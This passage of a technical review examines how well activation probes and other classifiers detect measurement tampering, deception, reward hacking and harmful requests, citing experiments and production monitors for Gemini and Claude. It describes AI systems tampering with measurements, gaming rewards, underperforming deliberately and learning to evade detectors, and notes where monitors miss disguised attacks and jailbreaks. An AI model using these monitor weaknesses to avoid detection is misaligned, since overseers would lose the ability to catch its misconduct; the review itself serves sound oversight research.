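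The two-feature example shows why this might work. Let f be the share of fake positives among the untrusted examples with all measurements positive, and suppose that the outcome never occurs when a measurement is negative. Leaving out the noise, the direction that remains after the removal gives a score proportional to

t − (1 − f)c

In the diamond dataset, f is 0.2, so trusted positives score 0.2, trusted negatives −0.2, real positives 0.2 and fake positives −1.8. A probe that learns from the trusted set to score positives above negatives will therefore also rank real positives above fake ones. With a = 1, b = 1.5 and the usual noise, its AUROC for distinguishing real from fake positives is about 0.89, compared with 0.78 without the removal.

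The drawback is that the trusted positives and negatives become hard to tell apart, with an AUROC of only 0.60. As f approaches zero, their scores become equal, and the trusted set no longer shows which end of the direction corresponds to positives. This agrees with what Roger and colleagues found when they varied the mix of diamond programs. Concept erasure did better than the evidence and dirtiness probes when fake positives were common relative to real ones, but those two probes were more reliable across different proportions.

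### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning changes the whole model. The model has one output for each measurement and another, the overall output, for whether they are all positive. Roger and colleagues train the individual outputs on every example, but they don't train the overall output on untrusted examples where all the measurements are positive. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite rule, but the appendix describes it this way.)

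Suppose that the model computes whether the diamond is there and, separately, whether someone has tampered with each measurement. It needs both for the individual outputs, but the first is enough for the overall output, because that output's training data lacks the examples that would reward using signs of tampering. The overall output should then be negative on a fake positive, even though the individual outputs are all positive.

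Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains the technique's success on the diamond programs, where its AUROC was 0.89. When they left out the part of training meant to keep the two kinds of information separate, the AUROC was 0.90. The technique should also fail if the model computes the overall output by combining its predictions for the individual measurements, because those predictions already include the effects of tampering.

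### Results on the four datasets

| Dataset | Baselines | Linear probes | Exclusion fine-tuning | Ceiling probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Worse than four other techniques | Evidence 0.93, dirtiness 0.91 | 0.89 | Higher than all of them |
| Generated stories | Near chance or reversed | Evidence best, far from perfect | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Text properties | Worse than the evidence and dirtiness probes | Evidence best, clearly below the ceiling | No clear benefit | Clearly higher |
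| Function correctness | Better than the other techniques | Worse than the baselines | Worse than the baselines | Low, but well above the baselines |

The evidence-of-tampering probe was the best technique on three of the four datasets. Like exclusion fine-tuning, it had no correct labels for the untrusted set. It still reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond programs, where it also outperformed the technique that retrained the whole model. A linear probe can therefore sometimes find the intended property even when the trusted labels are ambiguous.

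The paper says in one place that the best techniques came close to matching the ceiling probe on the diamond programs, and in another that they did not come close. The ceiling probe did better with a much higher learning rate than the one used for the main results, so the reported ceiling may be too low.

Roger and colleagues also introduced some bias when they chose which techniques to present. They tuned the training settings on measurement prediction, which requires no correct labels, but used correct labels to decide which techniques to include in the main paper. A developer with only the measurements could not have made that choice.

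The trusted-set probe had an AUROC significantly below 0.5 on the stories. Roger and colleagues conclude that some feature, which they do not identify, separates real from fake positives in the opposite direction to what the trusted examples suggest. The trusted stories are short and simple, so the probe may have relied on a difference in style between successful and unsuccessful plans that reverses in the longer, more elaborate stories.

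The results also depended on how difficult the stories were. Roger and colleagues made an easier version with a broader trusted set, fewer honest plans that sounded like tampering and no outside interference. The evidence and dirtiness probes scored almost perfectly on it. A developer who had tested them only on the easier stories would have been far too confident in them.

Function correctness was the only dataset on which the simple baselines performed best. The model predicted the test results poorly, and even a detector trained on correct labels was weak, so much of the information may have been missing from the activations. This result is therefore weaker evidence about generalisation than the result on the stories, where the ceiling probe was nearly perfect.

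A detector also needs a threshold, and Roger and colleagues show how to choose one without labels. They treated the scores of the positive diamond programs as a mixture of two normal distributions and assumed that the lower one came from the fake positives. They aimed for a threshold that would miss 5% of the fake positives. It missed 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. The method requires the scores to form two recognisable groups, and they might not if there were several kinds of tampering.

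### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other errors

The same team argues in the post *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that tampering should be easier to handle than supervisor errors in general. A weak supervisor can be wrong because a question is too hard. In tampering detection, the measurements are good enough to judge the outcome unless tampered with, so the detector does not have to correct errors of that kind.

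The argument for tampering detection relies on two structural features, which Roger and colleagues describe in the paper. Unlike the arguments for the confidence loss and Contrast-Consistent Search, it does not need the truth to be salient. According to the post, it is doubtful that the truth would be salient in a model trained to predict measurements that are often false.

Failed tampering may leave evidence. If a system hacks one of two security cameras, the recordings will contradict each other. If it hacks both badly, the pictures may look fake. An honest attempt that fails leaves nothing suspicious, because all the measurements show failure. The evidence-of-tampering probe is an attempt to use this difference.

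The other is that measurements can agree for different reasons. In the real positive above, all three measurements are positive because the diamond is there. In the fake positive, they agree because of a false shine function, a hard rock and a false printing function. Roger and colleagues imagine a helper who understands only how the model predicts measurements on trusted examples. The helper looks at how the model predicts one measurement and has to guess what it will predict for the others. On a real positive, the helper recognises the step that computes whether there is a diamond, and can infer that the other measurements will be positive too. On a fake positive, the computation looks unfamiliar, so the helper can't infer this. Exclusion fine-tuning is a simple attempt to use this difference.

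Both ideas depend on the model's internal computations having the same structure as the events they represent. Even if failed tampering leaves evidence in the world, a model that predicts measurements may not represent successful and failed attempts similarly. It might also recognise a diamond differently in simple and complicated programs, in which case real positives and trusted examples would have little in common. Roger and colleagues call their view that tampering will be easier to detect "quite speculative".

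Their own assessment of the datasets gives the argument some support. They think the diamond programs and the stories have both features, and the evidence probe improved on the baselines most clearly on these datasets. The probe did not help on function correctness, where passing some tests and failing others isn't evidence of a failed attempt at tampering, because ordinary bugs often produce the same pattern.

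The text-properties dataset fits this explanation less well. Its measurements can disagree by chance, so disagreement is poor evidence of tampering, yet the evidence probe still did notably better than the baselines. Four datasets are too few to show that the structure explains the results, especially since they also differ in size, model and difficulty.

The post treats the lack of a known reliable method for weak-to-strong generalisation as some evidence that none exists. By the same standard, the results on tampering are discouraging too, since no technique beat the baselines on all four datasets. The main reason to think tampering is the easier problem is the structural argument.

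### Objections

The evidence-of-tampering probe might learn only to recognise unusual examples. Its "tampering" class contains only untrusted examples and its other class only trusted ones, so the probe could learn to tell the two sets apart instead of detecting tampering. Real positives in the untrusted set are also unusual, so a probe that detected only unusual examples would not separate them from fake ones.

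Roger and colleagues partly addressed the problem by adding untrusted examples with only negative measurements to the class without tampering, so that being untrusted no longer predicted the label perfectly. A probe trained with these examples did about as well as the original on the diamond programs, which suggests that the original had learned more than which set an example came from. On the stories, however, the new probe did not do as well.

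Another competing label is whether the measurements will disagree. It matches the evidence probe's training labels exactly, but it can't separate real positives from fake ones, because the measurements all agree in both. To test this, Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The evidence probe then stopped working. Such a passage is unrealistic, but a capable model might well infer without one whether an inspector would notice something. The technique could therefore fail more often as models improve.

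Training a whole model from scratch on the evidence labels worked much better on these altered stories, with AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95 in some versions. Roger and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict measurements makes it more sensitive to whether evidence will appear, which affects what a probe learns afterwards. But on the original diamond and text-properties datasets, fine-tuning the whole model gave worse results than training a probe.

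A different problem arises if developers use the detector to train a system, for example by lowering its reward whenever the detector finds tampering. One reader of the post objected that this trains the system to avoid detection as well as tampering, and that a sufficiently capable system will eventually do better by avoiding detection. The authors replied that they hope tampering is clearly different in the model's internal computations, so that a detector based on them would keep working as models become more powerful. Their experiments can't settle the question, because the datasets were fixed and no system was trying to evade the detector.

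Critics also doubt that there is a clear line between tampering and doing well. When people rate a system's answers, politeness, flattery and manipulation can all improve the ratings, and they differ partly in degree. If developers penalise what they define as tampering, the system may learn behaviour that falls just outside the definition but has most of the same effects. One reply in the discussion accepts that there are borderline cases, but argues that a thorough analysis of many measurements would still avoid catastrophic mistakes, as long as those measurements describe what they usually describe.

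The post concedes that the approach's main weakness is the lack of a precise definition that would unambiguously show whether a dataset has the right structure. A developer therefore can't be sure in advance that a new task resembles the diamond programs more than the function-correctness dataset.

Some tasks also lack suitable measurements. Roger and colleagues restrict their proposal to concrete outcomes that people can check soon after an action, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity. The proposal would not help much with research whose value only becomes clear after years. The evidence-based approach would also have trouble when outsiders try to tamper with the measurements. If an AI system protected the cameras from an intruder, the traces of the intruder's failed attempt could resemble those of successful tampering.

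### Hand-built examples and later work

No model in these experiments had learned to tamper. People wrote the diamond templates, and GPT-4 followed instructions to write stories about deceptive systems. Roger and colleagues describe the datasets as toy versions of the problem. They suggest using reinforcement learning to train a system that has an incentive to tamper, partly because such a system would need to understand its tampering well enough to do it.

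It is also unclear how well the small diamond model understood the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, along with many common words from the templates, with arbitrary letters and retrained the model, it predicted the measurements almost as well as before, and the detectors' results were similar. The researchers take this as a hint that the model relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than its knowledge of Python. Those patterns were not limited to particular actions, though, because the detectors did about equally well on programs built from the hard templates left out of training.

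Few later papers have used the datasets. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) report competitive performance on them in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, using a method that does not use the measurements from the untrusted set. The method trains several classifiers to fit the trusted labels and to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier ends up following the outcome and another the measurements.

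A developer then has to choose between the classifiers. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correct labels from the new data, but a developer who is worried about tampering won't have these. The untrusted measurements could help, because the developer could check which classifier follows them. The developer also has to specify a minimum share of examples on which the classifiers should disagree. In tests on other image and text datasets, the method did poorly when this minimum was 50% and the true share was lower. In the diamond training data, the measurements and the outcome disagree on only about 10% of the untrusted programs.

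These results are also relevant to the argument that tampering is a special case. A method that ignores the untrusted measurements can't learn from their disagreement. If such a method does about as well as the evidence probe, the disagreement may matter less than Roger and colleagues suppose.

In later work on different data, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 12 "quirky" datasets and compared ways of detecting anomalies in how a model processes an input. Methods based on activations were the most accurate, though they could be more sensitive to the choice of layer than some alternatives. These datasets contain no sets of measurements that could disagree, so they can't test the evidence-of-tampering probe. Nobody seems to have published results on the original four datasets with the much more capable models released since 2023.

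## Linear probes against other classifiers, in experiments and in production

A linear probe's failure on new data is evidence against linear probes in particular only if another classifier would have done better with the same training labels. Ambiguous labels are just as ambiguous for a larger classifier, but it may learn a different property because it can combine activations in other ways or change them. Prompting a language model to classify differs more from using a probe, since the prompt describes the intended label in words and the model may need no training labels.

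### Fine-tuning

On data like the training data, fine-tuning the whole network usually beats a linear probe. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared the two methods on image classifiers under ten distribution shifts. In one, the classifier was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, it was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

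| Method | Average accuracy on similar data | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do worse. Suppose a network computes one feature, B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, from two inputs and multiplies it by a weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has set B₁ and B₂ to 1, so the network is correct when v = 2. In the training data, however, x₂ is always zero. Training a linear probe changes only v, which reaches 2, so the output is also correct when x₂ is not zero. Fine-tuning with small steps from v = 0 changes v and B₁ together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and B₁ = 1.60. B₂ stays at 1 because no training example involves x₂, so the network outputs 1.25x₂ where it should output 2x₂. Both methods fit the training data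 perfectly, but fine-tuning has changed the ratio of B₁ to B₂, which pre-training had set correctly.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. The result requires good pre-trained features and a large shift, in which the new data vary in directions missing from the training data. Their experimental results are consistent with both conditions. Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two shifts whose test images closely replicated the training images, and it could also do better when the pre-trained features were weaker. Stopping fine-tuning early did not help much. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probes tuned in the same way.

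The condition on features matters a great deal for truth probes. If the pre-trained feature in the example were x₁ − x₂, the probe would output −2x₂ and the fine-tuned network −1.25x₂. Both would be wrong, but the probe would be further off. A linear probe preserves any relation that pre-training put into the activations, including a misleading one between truth and popular belief. The ten image shifts are mainly evidence about the broad claim on distribution shift, because they were not designed to set a competing label against the intended one. The evidence for language models is mixed. Fine-tuning did worse than methods based on internal representations across Clymer's 69 shifts, but better than probes in the weak-to-strong experiments.

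### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few features, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands or even a million. People can often tell what a latent responds to, such as question marks or mentions of living rooms.

Researchers had reason to expect probes on latents to generalise better than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can put a little weight on every direction that helps it fit the training data, including many that reflect weak patterns that won't hold in other data. If harmful intent were a simple combination of a few latents, a probe restricted to a few latents would have to use those and leave out the weak patterns.

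Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with probes for harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Between training and testing, they changed the source of the requests and the text wrapped around them. Some wrappers were meant to get a harmful request past the model's safeguards, and others made harmful text innocuous, for example by asking only how many words it contained. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted data. No probe on a single latent could fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar data, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted data.

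One reason is that autoencoders lose information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the AUROC fell by 0.002 on data similar to the training data but by 0.048 on shifted data. A developer who tested only on similar data would have thought the loss negligible.

The linear probe did much better than the probes of Wang and colleagues, one of which detected 0.5% of the harmful requests in a new dataset. The training data probably explain much of the difference. The innocuous wrappers gave the DeepMind probe conflict examples, in which the vocabulary was harmful but the request was not. The DeepMind team had also removed a shortcut from an early version of their data, in which every harmful example was an instruction and only the ordinary set contained questions. They noticed it because an autoencoder latent for question marks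 separated the classes so well. The linear probe then outperformed the autoencoder on the cleaned data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification datasets. To avoid favouring autoencoders by picking winners after the fact, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance and gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on data with random label errors, autoencoder probes had no advantage over logistic regression.

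Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes under distribution shift on eight datasets, with changes such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression. The researchers then had a language model rank the eight latents in each of three failing probes by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one case and 0.052 in another, so irrelevant latents had caused some of the poor performance. In the third case, they concluded that the task needed all eight.

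Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that such experiments test the wrong thing. Even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly, he would not necessarily expect a probe to generalise better just because it used few latents. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of biographies, without any labels that isolated gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which he accepts made the result less impressive.

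Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when no available data can separate the wanted mechanism from the unwanted one. His example is a model that might report either what it thinks is correct or what it thinks a person believes. One respondent doubted that developers would face such cases if they put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Comparing probes on labelled benchmarks won't settle this disagreement, which is about whether developers can always create examples on which the two mechanisms give different answers.

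### Selecting principal components

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* comes close to the test Marks proposed, with a language model in place of a human reader. The researchers took role-play responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the 100 principal components, the directions along which the responses' activations vary most. For each component, a language model read the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it was likely to transfer. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate rounds and trained a new probe on those alone, with the same role-play labels as before.

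| Probe | AUROC, reports about insider trading | AUROC, deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the test task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test task, using 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A third dataset, also about insider trading, was uninformative because the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on it. The last two rows of the table show results that a developer could have achieved only with labels. For the third row, the researchers added one component at a time, always choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled examples from the test task. Choosing components without those labels recovered 78% of the possible gain on the reports but only 25% on deliberate underperformance.

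The improvement came from choosing directions by what they seemed to mean, which is information the training labels don't contain. Using fewer directions was not enough by itself. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets than the 19 chosen by the language model, and the components the original probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activation.

That information is only as reliable as the reader's judgement. In role-play data, a component that tracks whether the prompt calls for a deceiver could look much like one that tracks deception, and a reader might approve both. The experiment also used only one model and one training dataset.

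### Non-linear probes

A small neural network may be able to read a property that a model encodes in a way no weighted sum of its activations can extract. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) found a possible case in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes to predict, before GPT-OSS-20B began its answer, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. This model has adjustable reasoning effort, and it counted as solving a problem if the most common of its five answers was correct.

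The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The AUROC of a multilayer perceptron, the kind of non-linear probe that Azaria and Mitchell used, fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. The information was apparently still present at high effort but harder to read linearly.

The perceptron's advantage did not hold on related tasks. At medium effort, the perceptron scored 0.67 and the linear probe 0.70. When Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to predict the proportion of correct answers at high effort, the perceptron's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the true values, against 0.40 for the linear probe's. On coding problems at high effort, the perceptron scored 0.64 and the linear probe 0.69.

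These results concern readability more than generalisation, because the researchers trained separate probes for each level of effort. The transfer tests described earlier give little reason to expect non-linear probes to generalise better. The classifiers that failed on statements containing "not" were perceptrons, and Stacey and colleagues found that perceptrons and linear probes degraded by similar amounts.

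### Monitoring requests to Gemini

The most detailed evidence from a developer comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new data of both kinds, on very long prompts, and on attacks altered to evade safeguards. The long prompts from ordinary traffic averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

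Their basic linear probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

where n is the number of tokens and hⱼ is the activation at token j. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of a million tokens it is almost −1. The weights w still respond to the request, but the average hides it.

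Using the highest score instead would avoid this but make false alarms more likely in long prompts. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set one off about 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues designed a compromise between the two methods. Their probe passes each activation through a small neural network, computes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens, and outputs the highest average. The weights depend on the activations, as in an older design called an attention probe, which averages over the whole prompt.

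The table shows the share of attacks missed and, in the third column, the share of harmless prompts flagged. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The disguised attacks are requests that another model rewrote to look less suspicious.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
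|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| New window design | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
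| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The probes in the first two rows both learn their weights by averaging over tokens and differ only in how they combine the scores afterwards. The first missed 99.13% of long attacks and the second missed 1.73%, so the linear weights had generalised well enough to find an attack in a long prompt. But the second probe also flagged 13.55% of long ordinary prompts and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, which would make it unusable in practice.

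Broader training data fixed most of the attention probe's trouble with long prompts, just as adding new styles had helped the deception probes. Training on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The new design missed 3.03% without any long training examples. The new design helped much less with the other shifts, missing 42.46% of disguised attacks and 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations.

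Language models that had not seen the training labels also made errors, and Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. The larger Flash model did better on several shifts and had the lowest weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A variant of the new design had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write in one passage that the variant outperforms all the language models they tested. Repeated resampling showed that this variant and the main window design were both clearly better than the linear probes, but it could not distinguish the best designs from one another.

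One of the tests includes conflict examples supplied by security experts. These are harmless requests that are about cyberattacks but don't seek help with one, such as questions about how a past breach happened. The new probe design and Flash each missed 8.58% of short attacks, but the probe flagged 6.71% of these harmless requests, while Flash flagged 14.09%. The probe had trained on other examples of this kind, so it could learn how the experts distinguish harmless requests from attacks. Flash had only its prompt, and eight alternative prompts brought no significant improvement.

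### Pairing a probe with a language model

A developer can also combine the two classifiers in a cascade, where the probe decides the cases in which its score is very high or very low and passes the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and that a cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Referring 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

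A cascade can't help with an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because it never reaches the language model. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini, but their tests used attacks that people had curated or models had generated, not a sample of the attacks Gemini receives.

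Anthropic has reported a similar combination. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), screened conversations with separate language models, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model it protects. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probe combined with a small external classifier could be more robust than the small classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. All the systems compared were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

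The errors of the probe and the external classifier were also less correlated than those of two external classifiers. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, both will miss 1% of attacks if their errors are independent and 10% if their errors are identical. A probe can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the existing monitor.

Anthropic trained its probe on labels from another classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability instead of a yes or no. These labels could be wrong, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The probe's errors were more independent than those of a second external classifier, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show how often the probe repeats the labelling classifier's mistakes.

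Outside the large developers, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise interactions that might lead to significant harm. The probes generalised well to varied real-world data. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task, while using about a millionth of the computation.

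### Reward hacking and the supply of labels

Some researchers now use probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its reward is calculated instead of doing the task. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for signs of it while a model is still writing its response. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that probes based on the difference of averages detect it easily. It also reports that adjusting activations along directions found in coding tasks reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks. This is encouraging evidence that the directions transfer, but it doesn't test how well they classify new examples.

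These probes would be most useful for hacks that nobody can otherwise detect, but so far their training labels tend to come from cases that a program can check. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used each training environment's software to label every response as a hack or not. It trained probes on 80% of these responses and tested them on the other 20%, so a high score is little evidence that they would detect new kinds of hacking. A small forum experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, planted a bug in the reward for arithmetic problems. Its probes were nearly perfect, but simple checks of the model's output, such as matching strings, worked just as well.

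Production monitoring has the same advantage. Google's security experts could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and the team made its long attacks by inserting known harmful requests into long prompts, so every test example had a label. With these labels, the developers discovered that a probe missed 99% of the long attacks, and could tell that a new design had solved most of the problem. They could also collect harmless requests that resembled attacks and train on them.

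None of this would expose a human simulator, because people labelling the test set would make the same errors. The reports from Google and Anthropic are good evidence that probes can help detect behaviour that people recognise, and that developers can fix some failures once labelled tests reveal them. They provide almost no evidence about whether a probe will give the correct label or the labellers' one when the labellers are wrong.

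## What a decisive test would have to show

A probe can do well in most published tests and still track the wrong property, because the test data contain few or no examples on which the intended and competing labels differ. Some experiments include such examples but average the results on them with the results on all the others.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A probe trained on this supervisor's labels repeats 60 of those mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so its accuracy is 92%, compared with the supervisor's 90%. But a developer would build the probe to catch the supervisor's mistakes, and on those 100 questions it is right only 40% of the time.

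| | Supervisor right (900) | Supervisor wrong (100) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Probe that copies 60 mistakes and adds 20 | 98% | 40% | 92% |
| Probe with 8% random errors | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Probe that always contradicts the supervisor | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a probe that copies the supervisor's mistakes from one that errs at random, and neither can the performance gap recovered, which depends only on overall accuracy. Accuracy on the conflict examples is not enough by itself, since a probe that always contradicts the supervisor gets all of them right. Researchers need to report both overall accuracy and accuracy on the conflict examples.

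A decisive test also needs enough conflict examples. If a probe matches the truth on 40% of 100 such examples, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 50%, so the probe probably matches the supervisor more often than the truth. With only 20 examples, the interval is about 22% to 61%, which is too wide to show which one the probe matches more often.

### The requirements

A test of whether probes generalise as intended should meet these conditions:

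- The test data include conflict examples for a named competing label that is at least as salient as the intended one.
- The probe learns only from labels that a real supervisor could supply.
- A ceiling probe shows that the correct answer is linearly readable on the test data.
- The baselines include fine-tuning, prompting the model, and a classifier that sees only the text.
- The researchers choose the layer, sign and threshold without labels from the test data.
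- The results cover many different shifts, and each shift counts as one observation.

Salience matters because the test is easy when the competing label is barely salient. In the two-feature example, the probe ranks conflict examples better than chance whenever truth is the more salient feature. To compare the salience of the two labels, researchers could collect statements on which the labels vary independently, then measure how much the activations vary along the difference between the average activations for each label's two values. Researchers also need to name the competing label because otherwise they can't identify the conflict examples.

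The condition on training labels excludes some impressive results, such as the AUROC of 1.000 that Jayabahu's probes reached when trained on labelled rival trials. A developer who can label those trials doesn't face the original problem, so this result is an upper bound on how well a probe could do without those labels.

Each baseline rules out a different explanation. If a fine-tuned model makes the same mistakes on the conflict examples, the labels are probably at fault, and replacing the linear probe won't help. If the model answers correctly when asked, the probe is unnecessary. If a classifier based on word counts does just as well, the label can be predicted from the words in the text. For lie detection, the prompting baseline should include asking the model afterwards whether it lied. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) expect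 this question to work extremely well on many models trained to lie, because those models make little effort to hide it.

Choosing the layer with test labels can make a failed probe look successful. Jayabahu's ally-only probes did well at early layers and badly at the last, so a researcher could report either result by choosing the layer afterwards. Using test labels to choose the sign hides every result below 0.5, because flipping the sign moves it above 0.5. Using them to choose the threshold hides drift in the probe's scores that would affect a deployed monitor.

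The test would have to cover many shifts, because 10,000 examples from one new topic give a precise estimate for that topic but hardly any information about the next. If a probe passes on five shifts out of five, its true pass rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. It would need to pass on 59 in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5%. Both figures assume that the shifts are a random sample of those that will occur in use, but researchers usually pick whatever datasets they can find or build.

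### Control tasks and the ceiling

With enough weights and training examples, a ceiling probe may learn the task from its labels instead of reading something the model has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

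They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large perceptron were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the perceptron could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

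*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to the random tags in control tasks, because they never let a word such as "love" be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution to such a task is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity does not measure the probe alone. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still applies the method in the same form to part-of-speech tagging.

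A control for truth probes could give each city a random label and test whether a probe predicts that label in new statements about the same cities. If it does, a ceiling measured on familiar cities is too high, and the test statements should be about cities the probe has not seen. A good result on this control would not settle what the probe measures, because popular belief is no more random than truth, and a probe that tracks belief could be just as selective as one that tracks truth.

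### Supervisors that err and systems that tamper

In a weak-to-strong test, the probe has to succeed where the supervisor errs systematically, since random errors average out during training. A stronger test would train the probe on non-experts' answers to questions where many of them share a misconception, then score it against experts' answers. The main result would be the probe's accuracy on the questions most people get wrong.

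In a tampering test, the detector must distinguish real positives from fake ones produced by a kind of tampering absent from its training data. The diamond programs of Roger and colleagues could provide a demanding test. Their templates include decoys with the hardness or shine of a diamond, changes to Python's built-in functions, and fake vaults that replace the real one. Researchers could train the detector without any fake-vault programs and then test it on them.

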